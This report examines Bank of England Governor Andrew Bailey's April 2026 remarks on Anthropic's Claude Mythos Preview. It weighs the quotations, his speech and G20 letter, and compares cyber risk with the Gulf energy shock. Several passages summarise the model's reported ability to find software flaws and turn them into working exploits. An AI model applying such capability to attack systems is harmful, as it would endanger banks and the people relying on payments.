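# Andrew Bailey's warnings about Claude Mythos and cyber risk, April 2026

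## Who is Andrew Bailey, and what had Anthropic announced?

Andrew Bailey is the Governor of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank. On 14 April 2026, at Columbia University in New York, he said that the American AI company Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Cyber risk is the chance and likely cost of harm from computer systems being attacked or failing. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos for short), but kept it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Bailey returned to the subject that week in Washington, at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where he was also speaking as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

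### Bailey's two posts

The Bank of England's official biography, *Andrew Bailey*, gives his term as Governor as 16 March 2020 to 15 March 2028. He came to the question of Mythos with a background in financial supervision rather than technology. From 2013 he ran the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank that oversees banks and insurers, and from 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a separate UK regulator.

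The Bank of England sets Bank Rate, the interest it pays to high street banks that hold money with it, which influences what everyone else pays to borrow. It also supervises more than 1,300 firms and, by its own description, makes rules for them and requires them to hold enough capital and have adequate controls on risk. The Bank monitors the financial system as a whole for threats that no single firm would see or have reason to deal with. Cyber risk comes under both supervision and this wider monitoring. Financial stability means the system can keep providing payments, credit and other vital services under stress, so an attack that stopped payments for several days would damage it even if every bank involved were solvent.

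Bailey became chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) on 1 July 2025 for a three-year term, while staying on as Governor. The G20 group of large economies set up the FSB, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries plus Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, along with international bodies. The FSB is not based on a treaty, and its decisions do not legally bind its members. It describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure".

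Bailey had real powers over British banks. As FSB chair, he could put a subject in front of finance ministers, ask for work on it and press members to act, but he could not order a bank in Frankfurt or New York to do anything. Neither post made him a regulator of AI developers. Much of what an FSB chair can do about a new danger is talk about it, which is one reason to look closely at what Bailey said.

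### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose forty banks buy the same payments program from one software firm. The program requires a second employee to approve any transfer above £10,000, but because of a programming oversight, it does not require a new approval if a clerk later changes the amount. This oversight is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. It could remain for fifteen years without doing any harm, since honest clerks have no reason to change an approved amount.

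A criminal who notices the flaw still needs a clerk's stolen password, a payment routine enough to be approved without a second look, and a foreign account to receive the money after the amount is changed from £12,000 to £12 million. The complete working method is called an exploit. The software firm can remove the vulnerability with a patch, which is a change to the software. Here, the patch might be a line or two of code that requires new approval whenever the amount changes.

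Much then depends on whether the criminal or the firm finds the flaw first. If the criminal does, the banks face a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and have no patch to install. If the firm does, the banks are better off but not yet safe. Each of the forty will want to test the patch before installing it, because a faulty update can itself stop payments. One bank installs it overnight, while another waits until after the end of the quarter. In the meantime, the criminal can also get the patch, compare the new version of the program with the old one, and see which line changed.

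Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that remains unpatched on some machines. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. It describes them as in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows attackers where to look.

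An AI model that is good at this work can help both the firm and the criminal find the flaw faster, and can speed up writing the patch or the exploit. It probably does much less to speed up the slow last stage, in which forty separate banks test and install the patch. Attackers stand to gain most from a faster exploit during that stage. The security problem also concerns central bankers because the banks share the program, so a single flaw exposes all forty on the same day.

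### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic published its claims about Mythos on 7 April 2026, when hardly anyone outside the company and its partners could check them. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities that it rated as high-severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws.

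Anthropic gave three main examples, all of which the software's maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program used in many other products. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In the third, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

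*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account from the same day, described a fairly simple method. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave Mythos a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report. A second copy of Mythos filtered out trivial findings, and human contractors checked the most serious ones before Anthropic passed them on. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

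For anyone worried about crime, the results on exploits matter more than the number of flaws found. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning. If that holds generally, lack of skill is a much smaller barrier to serious hacking than it was. But the researchers thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit, and Mythos failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it found in software that cloud providers use to keep their customers' systems apart.

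Over 99% of the "thousands" of vulnerabilities Anthropic reported had no patch yet, so it could not responsibly publish their details. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The larger totals for severe flaws depend on the remaining reports being about as reliable. Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were difficult to verify, and published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that they could later prove which findings they had on the day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its product look formidable, but the three patched examples were public and specific. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also judged Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

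Anthropic set up Project Glasswing rather than selling Mythos openly. The programme gave selected organisations early use of the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Press reports at the time usually said that about 40 companies had the model, a figure that probably leaves out the named partners. In June, Anthropic put the initial number of organisations at roughly 50 and added about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it announced that members would move into a broader access scheme for vetted security professionals.

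Anthropic held Mythos back mostly because of cyber risk. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, explained that the skills that help defenders could also speed up attackers if everyone had them. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to reach similar abilities before long, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. It also wanted time to build safeguards that detect and block dangerous outputs, which it planned to try first on a less risky model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to hold the model back.

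White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until US officials "have figured everything out". But Anthropic's announcement mentioned only continuing discussions with the government.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expected defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually, as had happened with earlier automated tools for finding bugs. But they worried about the period before that, which they thought "may be tumultuous" however carefully the company released the model.

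### The Gulf shock

The war began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated against energy plants in the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a key shipping route for oil and gas, and by mid-April President Trump had ordered a naval blockade around Iran's ports, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The Gulf shock is the rise in energy prices and market volatility that followed. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published on 14 April, forecast inflation of 4.4% and global growth of 3.1% for the year, compared with the 3.4% growth it would have forecast without the war. Those figures assumed a short war, with energy prices up 19% and oil averaging $82 a barrel. If oil averaged about $100 instead, the IMF expected growth of 2.5%. Brent crude, the international benchmark, had recently been trading at around $100. Market volatility had so far been "relatively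 subdued", according to the outlook's first chapter, the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026).

Bailey had this shock in mind when he wrote to finance ministers and central bank governors ahead of a G20 meeting on 16 April. He warned that several weak points in the financial system could give way at the same time, a "double or triple whammy". The Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary of the letter listed government bond markets, high asset prices and private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make outside the banking system. It mentioned AI only as a sector with stretched valuations. Most policymakers had likewise expected the IMF meetings to be about the war, private credit and government debt, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

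### From the announcement to Columbia

Financial authorities in three countries began looking into Mythos within a week of hearing about it. Bailey's institution, the Bank of England, was one of them and had started before he spoke.

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos and Project Glasswing. On the same day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, gathered the heads of large US banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and models like it. They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, but some of Bloomberg's unnamed sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system.
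- 9 April: Bloomberg broke the news of the Treasury meeting.
- 10 April: Hassett confirmed it on Fox News. In Canada, the central bank and the finance ministry met bank executives to discuss cybersecurity, with Mythos among the topics, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).
- 12 April: The Financial Times reported that the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury were holding urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and major banks. Reuters relayed the story in The Express Tribune's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026).
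- 13 April: A Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) had the Bank putting Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) within two weeks. CMORG is where the Bank, other UK authorities and financial firms prepare for disruption, and its members include eight of the country's biggest banks.
- 14 April: The IMF published its outlook in Washington, and Bailey spoke at Columbia.

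## What exactly did Bailey say at Columbia University?

Bailey's remark was one long sentence, and neither of the two news agencies that quoted it printed all of it. Schomberg and Bruce's Reuters report ends the quotation at the word "open". Bloomberg's version, which appeared later that week in The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, omits a few words in the middle but includes a joke at the end.

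| Part of the sentence | Reuters (Schomberg and Bruce) | Bloomberg (in The Star) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "It would be reasonable to think that the events in the Gulf" | Same words |
| Comparison | "are the most recent challenge to us in this world" | Same words |
| Date | "until, I think it was last Friday," | Only "until", outside the quotation marks |
| Turn | "you wake up to find that" | Same words |
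| Anthropic | "Anthropic may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" | Same words |
| Ending | Not printed | "and you think, what did I do wrong in a past life" |

The two versions joined together probably give the whole sentence. They agree word for word where they overlap, and Bloomberg can't have taken all of its quote from the Reuters story, which lacks the ending, so Bailey very likely used these words. City AM's *Bank of England* also stops at "open" and matches Reuters exactly, so City AM may have copied the quote from Reuters.

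### An event about something else

Columbia had invited Bailey to talk about central banks. The host's note, Institute of Global Politics' *IGP Hosts Bank of England Governor to Discuss Central Bank Independence* (2026), lists the event as a conversation with Alan Taylor under the title "Rethinking Central Bank Independence in an Era of Financial Instability". Taylor is a professor at Columbia and also Bailey's colleague, as an external member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets Bank Rate. The description of Columbia's YouTube video, Columbia SIPA's *Rethinking Central Bank Independence in an Era of Financial Instability*, presents the event as a discussion of the value of money.

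Bailey also gave a prepared speech, but the published text, *Central bank independence: in need of further thinking* (2026), does not contain the remark or the words Anthropic, Mythos or AI. He could have departed from his script, but he more likely made the remark in the discussion with Taylor or in answer to a question. Schomberg and Bruce attribute his criticism of the present form of independence to "his speech", but the Anthropic sentence only to "an event".

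A summary by the Chinese newswire Jin10, carried in English by Coinlive, fits this. In it Bailey discusses Mythos, the war in Iran as a supply shock, and how UK interest rates should respond, none of which his prepared text covered. The translation is rough and doesn't name the event, but it includes a recognisable version of a question about Mythos that Reuters reported from Columbia.

Bailey thanked eleven people for their comments on the speech, but he probably improvised the sentence about Anthropic, so its exact wording deserves less weight than a line in the prepared speech would. He had already considered the subject, though. The Bank had arranged to discuss Mythos with the banks at CMORG, and Bailey went on to say what he thought regulators needed to find out.

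### "Crack the whole cyber risk world open"

Bailey's main hedge was "may have found", which left open whether Anthropic had such a method at all. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* dropped this hedge when it reported him as warning that the model "could" crack the cyber risk world open. "Could" sounds like a claim that the model is able to do this, which Bailey did not make.

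The meaning of "crack open" is less clear. It can suggest breaking into a safe, solving a problem or opening a closed market. Bailey applied it to "the whole cyber risk world", which is an odd phrase if he simply meant computers. In his speech that day, he used "the world of financial stability" to mean a field of work. If he used "world" the same way here, he meant that Anthropic may have upended cyber risk management, including the assumptions that banks and their supervisors make about how hard it is to break in.

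City AM took him to be talking about cracking "cybersecurity systems", which has some support because he went straight on to ask about vulnerabilities. The two readings are similar in practice, because if a model can easily find usable flaws in most software, everyone who manages cyber risk has to rethink some of their assumptions. On either reading, Bailey did not say that an attack had happened or was coming, and he made no prediction about banks. None of his other reported remarks that day support "whole", the strongest word in the phrase.

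Bailey did not name Mythos in the remarks that Reuters and Bloomberg quoted. He referred to "Anthropic" and "this new version of the product", and the reporters supplied the name. He clearly meant Mythos, but he was talking like a supervisor who had heard about a worrying new release, and he offered no technical judgment of his own.

If the quotation is cut off at "open", it reads as plain alarm, but the joke at the end makes it a rueful story about a regulator's week. Asking what you did wrong in a past life is a way of complaining, not very seriously, that your bad luck must be a punishment. Bailey had some reason to complain. His term as Governor had begun just as the pandemic set off the "Dash for Cash", in which frightened firms drew on their bank credit lines and hoarded the money. Six years later he had to deal with a war, an energy shock and now Mythos.

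Still, the joke depends on the news being bad, so it makes Bailey sound less solemn without playing down the possible danger. It also supports reading the Gulf comparison modestly, as a remark that one problem had arrived on top of another, although City AM reported that he had put the two threats on the same scale.

### "Last Friday"

Bailey spoke on a Tuesday, so "last Friday" was 10 April, three days after Anthropic announced Mythos. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, published that Friday, correctly dated the launch to "earlier this week". Bailey hedged with "I think", and either misremembered the day or was recalling when the story reached people like him.

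The second explanation fits the news fairly well. By Friday other outlets, including RTÉ, had picked up Bloomberg's story about the US Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs. Anyone in finance who had missed Anthropic's announcement that Tuesday would very likely have seen this story.

Bloomberg's Friday story reported that regulators class all the banks called to the meeting as systemically important, which means that the failure of any of them could threaten the wider system. None of Anthropic's published examples involved a financial institution, but in one, its security team had used Mythos to compromise a web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site the user had open. The team gave the victim's bank as an example of such a site.

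The story also cited a Telegraph report that the Bank of England would meet senior bank and insurance executives about their preparations. So Bailey's staff were probably working on Mythos by the time he woke up that Friday, and "you wake up to find" is a storytelling phrase that shouldn't be taken as an admission that he learned of it from the newspapers. But if he had the day right, he may have been struck as much by Bessent and Powell summoning bank chiefs as by anything in Anthropic's technical account.

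### What Bailey wanted to find out

Schomberg and Bruce began their report by saying, in their own words, that central banks and regulators must "quickly" understand the new model. They quoted Bailey as saying that regulators wanted to "work out what this actually means", and then asking how far the new version would be able to "identify vulnerabilities in other systems which can be exploited for cyberattack purposes".

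Anthropic said it had already shown this, but a week after the announcement, Bailey was treating the company's central claim as something for regulators to check. He was also asking about the extent of the model's abilities. There was little dispute that Mythos could find some flaws, since the makers of the affected software had patched several of them. A bank supervisor needs to know whether the model can find flaws in the systems that banks run, and whether an attacker could use them.

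His other comments were about cyber risk in general. He said it had risen faster than any other risk on regulators' list of concerns in recent years, and called it "the one that never goes away". Regulators and firms have to keep mitigating it, he said, but "the threat actors will move on". City AM tied "never goes away" to the cyber threat from AI, which is narrower than what Reuters reported. American Banker attributed the line to the speech, which does not contain it.

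A bank with too little capital can raise more, and its supervisor can check that it has done so, but even if a bank fixes every flaw it knows of this month, attackers will look for a different one next month. Regulators require banks to hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures, though Bloomberg noted that these risks are harder to measure than losses on loans or in markets.

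Bailey was describing cyber risk, a problem he had long worried about and that Mythos might make worse.

### The speech on central bank independence

Most of the event was about whether governments should leave financial stability to independent central banks, as many now do with interest rates. Bailey thought the case for doing so was just as good in principle, but that the arrangements were weaker in practice.

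Bailey began with the standard argument for central bank independence over interest rates, which economists call time consistency. If a government promises 2% inflation, it can bring unemployment down for a while by letting inflation rise to 4% after firms and workers have agreed wages on that basis. But people learn to expect this and ask for bigger pay rises from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Handing the decision to an independent central bank prevents the government from breaking its promise in this way.

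Financial stability poses a similar problem. Governments want safe banks, but they also want lending and growth, which they can increase for a time by relaxing the rules. Bailey argued that a central bank's contract is looser for financial stability than for inflation. Anyone can check whether an inflation target has been met, but no single number measures financial stability, where success "comes when nothing happens". Ten years without a banking crisis might mean that supervisors did well, were lucky, or missed trouble that was building up.

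The politics are harder too. A change in interest rates affects nearly everyone a little, while a rule on bank capital affects particular firms a lot, and those firms lobby. Bailey thought the pressure was worst when a supervisor tells an individual firm to do something it would not have chosen. Financial stability also involves writing rules, which sometimes need new laws, and that brings in ministers and parliaments.

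All this tends to make policy follow the prevailing mood. Governments and central banks neglected financial stability before the financial crisis and rushed to address it afterwards. The lobbying grows as the memory of a crisis fades, although calm years are the best time to build defences.

Bailey's remedy was to give central banks one stated purpose, the value of money, an idea he traced to the 17th-century philosopher John Locke. Interest-rate policy would protect what money can buy. Financial stability policy would protect its face value, so that a pound in one person's bank account is worth the same as a pound in anyone else's. He hoped this would stop people from treating financial stability as a side issue or as at odds with controlling inflation. Without this purpose, he said, central banks' independence over financial stability was "not as robust, and I would argue not robust enough".

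He was fairly tentative about the idea, saying it needed "to have its tyres kicked". One difficulty is that much of finance now takes place outside banks, in funds whose investors know they can lose money. Bailey acknowledged that the FSB spends more time on this part of the system than on banks, but answered that these funds still depend on banks for ready cash. OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey's rethink of central bank independence needs one more step* (2026), a commentary from a central banking think tank, welcomed the move beyond inflation but called for him to take the argument further.

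The subject was topical in April 2026. President Trump was calling for lower interest rates and repeatedly attacking Powell, and the British finance minister, Rachel Reeves, had pushed regulators, including the Bank, to give more weight to economic growth.

### Where the speech touches the remark

Bailey mentioned cyber risk once in the speech, in passing. He was explaining that financial stability overlaps with the work of many other parts of government, which then expect a say in it, and he gave "IT security, cyber risk, etc." as an example. The response to Mythos illustrates his point, though he is not on record as making the connection. According to Insurance Journal, the CMORG meetings that the Bank was planning would include the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre. A central bank can set interest rates without any of them, but it can't do much on its own about a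 flaw in a widely used operating system.

American Banker reported that Bailey tied cyber risk directly to the broader mandates of central banks, but the published speech has no such passage. According to Jin10's summary, he said that cyber risk shows how broad the risks to financial stability are, so he may have made a similar point in the discussion. However, the summary is a loose translation and therefore weak evidence.

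A cyberattack fits rather awkwardly into Bailey's proposed scheme. If thieves emptied thousands of accounts, people would doubt that their money was still in the bank, which would threaten the value of money in his sense. But if an attack stopped all payments for a week, every pound would keep its face value even though nobody could spend it. Bailey allowed for this sort of case in general terms when he said that stable money might be "necessary but not sufficient" for keeping financial services running. He left open how far an independent central bank's job should extend beyond money itself, and much of what people feared from Mythos falls into that area.

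Bailey also quoted the economist Hyman Minsky, who wrote that as a crisis recedes, bankers and officials come to believe in a new era and naturally ignore "Cassandra-like warnings" that nothing basic has changed. Bailey said that after he had used the quotation once before, someone politely suggested it was time to retire Minsky. He thought this proved Minsky's point.

Bailey was talking here about financial crises and the lobbying that follows them, not about Mythos, though his other remarks that day could suggest a link. Minsky's description also fits the Mythos case poorly. He was describing people who believe the world has changed when it hasn't, whereas the worry about Mythos was that something basic had changed. In mid-April, nobody in Bailey's position was ignoring that worry. Minsky's description would start to apply only if months went by without a serious attack and banks began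 to resent the cost of preparing for one.

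## Did Bailey say Mythos was as great a threat as the Gulf conflict?

Bailey did not say in any of his reported remarks that Mythos was as great a threat as the Gulf conflict. City AM wrote that he had suggested the model was a threat to the global economy "as large as the war in Iran", but the only support it gave was his sentence about waking up to the Anthropic news. In that sentence he called the Gulf "the most recent challenge", which refers to its timing rather than its severity.

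### Order or size?

Bailey may have been describing only the order in which his problems arose. He had thought the war was the latest, and then a newer one arose. City AM took him to be comparing how much damage each could do.

City AM's reading has some merit. Bailey didn't need to mention the Gulf, and nobody would say that a war had seemed the latest challenge until something trivial happened. By pairing the two, he implied that Mythos was serious enough to discuss alongside a conflict that had closed the Strait of Hormuz. But the pairing doesn't show that he considered them equal threats, because a new problem can be important without being as bad as the previous one.

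City AM's paraphrase also changed what was under threat to the global economy. Bailey spoke of a challenge "to us in this world" at an event about central banking, where "us" most naturally means central bankers and regulators. Schomberg and Bruce, in *BoEs Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, quoted the same sentence and made no comparison of size. Bailey's words support the reading that he was talking about order rather than size, though they also imply that Mythos was serious.

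In New York, before he travelled to Washington, Bailey called the Gulf shock "another large shock in the world economy" and "a major supply shock", according to LBC's *Middle East conflict sparked major supply shock, says Bank of England boss* (2026). Later that week he told the BBC that the world faced a "very big energy shock" and that a faster return of energy supplies from the Gulf was "really critical at this moment", as LBC's *Bank will not rush into moving rates despite ‘big energy shock’, says Bailey* reported. His nearest equivalent for Mythos was "a very serious challenge for all of us", in the Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. That is strong language, but he didn't compare the challenge with the energy shock.

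The same report described Mythos as the subject many people at the IMF meetings most wanted to discuss, ahead of the war. This fits Bailey's "until" rather well, but it is poor evidence about the size of the threat, because officials had been discussing the war for six weeks and Mythos for one.

### What Bailey put in writing

The Financial Stability Board published Bailey's letter to the G20 with his warning of a "double or triple whammy". The letter is dated 13 April, the day before he spoke at Columbia. Most of its three pages are about what the war could do to already fragile financial markets.

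Bailey worried that a few funds had borrowed heavily to make similar bets in several countries' government bond markets. If a loss forces one fund to sell, the price falls and the others may have to sell too. He also said wider trouble could start if investors, who had so far reacted mostly to the prospect of higher inflation, began to expect much weaker growth. Share prices could then drop abruptly while doubts were already spreading about the value of private assets.

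In his letter to the world's finance ministers, Bailey discussed AI only as an expensive sector and did not mention cyber risk, Anthropic or Mythos. The omission would be strange if he believed on the Monday that Mythos threatened the world economy as much as the war did.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published on 1 April, had similar priorities. It sets out the risk assessment of the committee that watches over the UK financial system, of which Bailey is a member. The committee thought that shares in American AI companies were expensive, and that private credit funds could lose money on loans to software firms whose business AI might take away. It then discussed AI within the financial system in six paragraphs.

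There the committee recalled four channels through which AI could threaten financial stability:

- the use of AI by banks and insurers
- AI in financial markets
- operational problems at the companies that supply AI services
- cyber risks from AI

The record contains no separate finding on the cyber channel. The committee mainly concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangered the whole system, though this could change quickly. It asked for more work on agentic AI (software that acts by itself) in payments and financial markets.

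This analysis mostly covered banks' own use of AI, whereas Mythos raised the risk of other people using AI against banks. A bank that had banned AI entirely would have looked very safe by the committee's test while still running operating systems in which Mythos could find flaws. The committee met eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, so it understandably did not discuss the model. But the record shows that AI-assisted hacking was a recognised risk, though not yet a prominent one.

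### Why the letter left Mythos out

Bailey's reasons for omitting Mythos can only be inferred, but the simplest explanation is that he had too little time. Anthropic announced the model on a Tuesday, and the letter is dated the following Monday. Parts of the text also seem to date from March. Bailey's warning that "multiple vulnerabilities could crystallise at the same time" repeats the committee's wording exactly, and the rest of the sentence is very close. He had probably settled the letter's argument before he heard of Mythos. But he could still have added a line about it, since the Bank was already arranging to discuss the model with British banks.

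Or he may have thought the subject lay outside the usual work of the FSB, which has no role in fixing software. This explanation looks weak in hindsight, because Bailey's August letter to the G20 warned that new AI models could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks, as Gizmodo's *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy* reported.

He more likely left Mythos out because nobody had assessed it. The dangers in the letter had evidence behind them. The Bank knew, for example, that hedge funds had cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by £19 billion since the war began, and that they still owed £74 billion. On Mythos, regulators had little beyond Anthropic's account and AISI's early judgment. Bailey planned to say the next day that regulators needed to "work out what this actually means", so he had good reason not to put the threat in a formal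 letter yet.

A lack of time and the lack of an assessment together probably explain the omission. If so, the letter doesn't show that Bailey thought Mythos was a minor threat, but it does make it less likely that he had a considered view of the threat's size. He would have needed one to say it was as great as the war.

### Uncertain or unpredictable

In the letter, Bailey distinguished uncertainty from unpredictability. He defined uncertainty as the difficulty of assigning a probability to an expected outcome, and unpredictability as whether anyone can predict the outcome at all. He thought the war had increased both. He did not apply the distinction to Mythos, but it helps explain why it was so hard to compare the size of the two threats.

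Much of what people didn't know about the Gulf in April was uncertainty in this sense. Nobody could say how long the strait would stay closed, but anyone could list the possibilities and work out roughly what each would cost. The IMF had already done so for two oil prices. A World Economic Forum podcast described a survey in which chief economists rated the closure on a scale where the economic impact of Covid-19 was 100. They put it at 72 if the strait reopened in June, and the previous year's tariff turmoil at about 40. These were rough opinions about the size of each shock. The Bank could also compare the market moves up to late March with those in the scenario it had used to test banks in 2025, which were larger.

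No such list existed for Mythos. It was unclear whether criminals would get hold of a comparable model, which systems they would attack with it, and whether the owners would have patched those systems by then. An attack might take one bank's website offline for an afternoon or stop a country's payments for a week.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack would do ten times as much damage as the Gulf shock. The expected damage would equal that of the Gulf shock if the chance of such an attack were one in ten, but only a hundredth of that if the chance were one in a thousand. In April 2026 nobody had good grounds for choosing between those probabilities, and the tenfold figure would also have been a guess. The Gulf shock had already happened, so only the amount of damage was in dispute.

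François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, compared Mythos with the Gulf more carefully than City AM did. According to The American Bazaar, he told the BBC that Mythos was "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". He said everyone knows where the Strait of Hormuz is and how large it is, while Mythos was an "unknown, unknown". DAC Beachcroft, a law firm writing about cyber insurance, later attributed much the same phrase to finance ministers at the meetings in general.

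Champagne's contrast is strongest as a point about location. A supply shock that starts in one strait has an obvious remedy, and Bailey said in New York that the best way to deal with such shocks is at the source. Ships can start moving again, even if damaged oil and gas plants take longer to recover. The flaws that Mythos found were spread across software on a vast number of machines with different owners. Withholding Mythos would not remove those flaws or stop another developer from building a model that could find them.

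He was less convincing on size. The economic damage depends mostly on how long the strait stays closed, and little on its width. An "unknown, unknown" is strictly something that people don't even know they are missing, but by the time ministers were discussing Mythos, they knew roughly what they needed to find out, and Bailey had already stated the main question at Columbia.

The risk has since become somewhat less unpredictable. In July the Bank's Financial Policy Committee set out three indicative scenarios for frontier AI, according to a summary by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. Supervisors can use these as a basis for estimating how likely each outcome is.

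### How each shock would spread

An energy shock affects people first through prices and then through their incomes. The restrictions on shipping through Hormuz raised the price of crude oil and, in turn, petrol. Bailey (2026) told Rachel Reeves in a letter of 30 April that higher motor fuel prices were the main reason UK inflation had risen from 3.0% in February to 3.3% in March, a larger rise than the Bank had expected. Drivers who spend more on petrol have less to spend in shops, so businesses that don't sell energy lose sales while their own fuel bills rise.

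Bailey called these the first-round effects. Second-round effects follow if workers ask for higher wages to make up for lost income and firms raise prices to pay for those wages. Bailey (2026) acknowledged in *Monetary Policy Press Conference* that a central bank can't keep higher world energy prices out of the country. It tries to stop them from causing general inflation, if necessary by raising interest rates.

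Financial markets can pass on the shock well before the central bank acts. By late March, the average rate on a new two-year fixed mortgage in the UK had already risen by about 0.8 percentage points. That adds roughly £1,600 to the first year's interest on a £200,000 loan. The Bank estimated that 5.2 million mortgage holders could face higher payments by the end of 2028, although it expected the typical increase to be modest.

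The rest of the process is slow. In late September, nearly seven months after the war began, Bailey still described the effect on other prices as "subdued" and said it was "very early days", according to LBC's *Bailey's warning* (2026). The Bank then expected inflation to reach 4.2% in the first quarter of 2027. *Inflation peak could be lower if energy prices hold, says Bailey* (Ingham, 2026) reported that he told MPs in November that the peak would be lower if oil and gas prices held. A central bank facing this kind of shock has time to watch its effects and revise its forecast.

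A serious cyberattack would probably give it much less time. If an attacker disabled the forty banks' shared payments program on a Thursday afternoon, a bakery couldn't pay its staff on Friday or its flour supplier on Monday, even though prices hadn't risen and every bank was as solvent as it was that morning. The supplier would then be missing money it was counting on to pay its own bills.

Meanwhile, customers of a bank that uses a different program see the news and withdraw their savings in case theirs is next. The technical failure has then become a loss of confidence, which can spread to banks that were not attacked. The Bank of England could lend cash to a sound bank facing withdrawals, but it could not repair the program or restore missing records, and changing interest rates would not help. *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which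 serves central banks, likewise notes that cyberattacks can disrupt critical infrastructure as well as cause financial losses.

Bailey's main reassurance about the Gulf, given in New York, was that the UK was in a much better place because it had spent some 17 years since the financial crisis building a resilient banking system. Much of that resilience consists of capital to absorb losses and ready cash to meet withdrawals. Both are very useful when high energy bills leave borrowers unable to repay their loans. They also help with some consequences of a cyberattack, but they don't get payments working again.

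Bailey's point about the order of the two shocks matters even without any claim about their size, because each could make the other worse. A bakery that has spent its cash reserve on higher energy bills, for example, can survive fewer days if a cyberattack stops its incoming payments. In March, the Financial Policy Committee warned of "large, frequent and potentially overlapping shocks" and said that the effect of the war would depend partly on whether other shocks arrived around the same time. By July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) included both the Middle East and the cyber risks from frontier AI among its main concerns.

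## What did Bailey add at the IMF meetings in Washington?

In Washington, Bailey described how AI like Mythos could lead to cyberattacks and asked when governments should write rules for it. He is not on record as raising either point at Columbia. In his reported remarks that week, he did not estimate how likely an attack was or how much damage it would do.

Bailey also attended a forum on global imbalances, meaning large and lasting gaps between what countries earn abroad and what they spend there, on Wednesday 15 April (Magana, Associated Press photograph in *IMF World Economic Outlook*, 2026). He told the BBC that the Bank faced a "very, very difficult" decision on interest rates on 30 April, according to Alliance News' *Bank won't rush into moving rates despite "big energy shock"* (2026). Bank Rate was 3.75%. Before the war, forecasters had expected cuts, but some now thought it might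 rise.

### "A very serious challenge for all of us"

This phrase comes from the Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The report mentions events on Thursday 16 April, so it appeared no earlier than that day. Bailey followed the phrase with "It reminds us how fast the AI world moves."

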